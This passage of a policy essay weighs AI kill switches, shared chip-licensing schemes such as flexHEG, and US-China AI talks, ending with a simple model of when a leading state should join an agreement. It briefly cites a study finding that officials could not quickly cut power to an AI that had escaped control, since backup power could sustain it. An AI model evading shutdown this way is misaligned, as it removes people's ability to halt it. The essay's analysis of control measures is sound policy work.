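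Politicians disagree even about whether governments should have the power to shut down AI in their own countries. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports. The quotation in that title reflects a common objection that a country that stops its own AI would still face systems built elsewhere. Shared licensing is meant to overcome this by covering several countries. But *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that it is dangerously unclear who should use an AI kill switch, what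 it would turn off and when that would be justified. Involving more countries would make those questions harder to settle.

Licences are also poorly suited to emergencies. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) compares these switches with the systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped control. Data centres' backup power could also keep it running. Licensing may not fill this gap in time, because refusing to renew a week-long licence could leave the system running for days. The argument for licensing is stronger when the danger is a training run that takes months.

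### Would the strongest supplier share control?

The United States has the most to give up under a mutual scheme. Its export controls let it act alone, whereas the scheme would give foreign governments a say over chips in American data centres. But it has no operating licences for chips abroad today, so holding one of five keys to chips in China as well as its own would give it a new power. China would have little reason to accept such licences unless American chips were under the same rules.

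The United States and China have started talking about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reported that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also claimed the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. None of the reported points concerns control over chips.

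American chip policy has moved in the other direction. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the defence bill the House released on 8 December would further restrict China's access to AI chips. In June the government briefly cut off foreign users of two American AI models, which Reiners argues made Europe want its own AI more. A government willing to cut off its allies is unlikely to share control of chip licences with a rival.

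Aarne and Petrie themselves think major governments would probably have to regard AI as comparable in danger to nuclear weapons before accepting anything like flexHEG. Their model roughly estimates how worried a leading state would have to be. If the state valued winning at 1.5 and had an 80% chance of winning outside the agreement, it should join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. If it valued winning at 2, that threshold would rise to 37.5%. The other states could lower these thresholds by offering the leader better terms.
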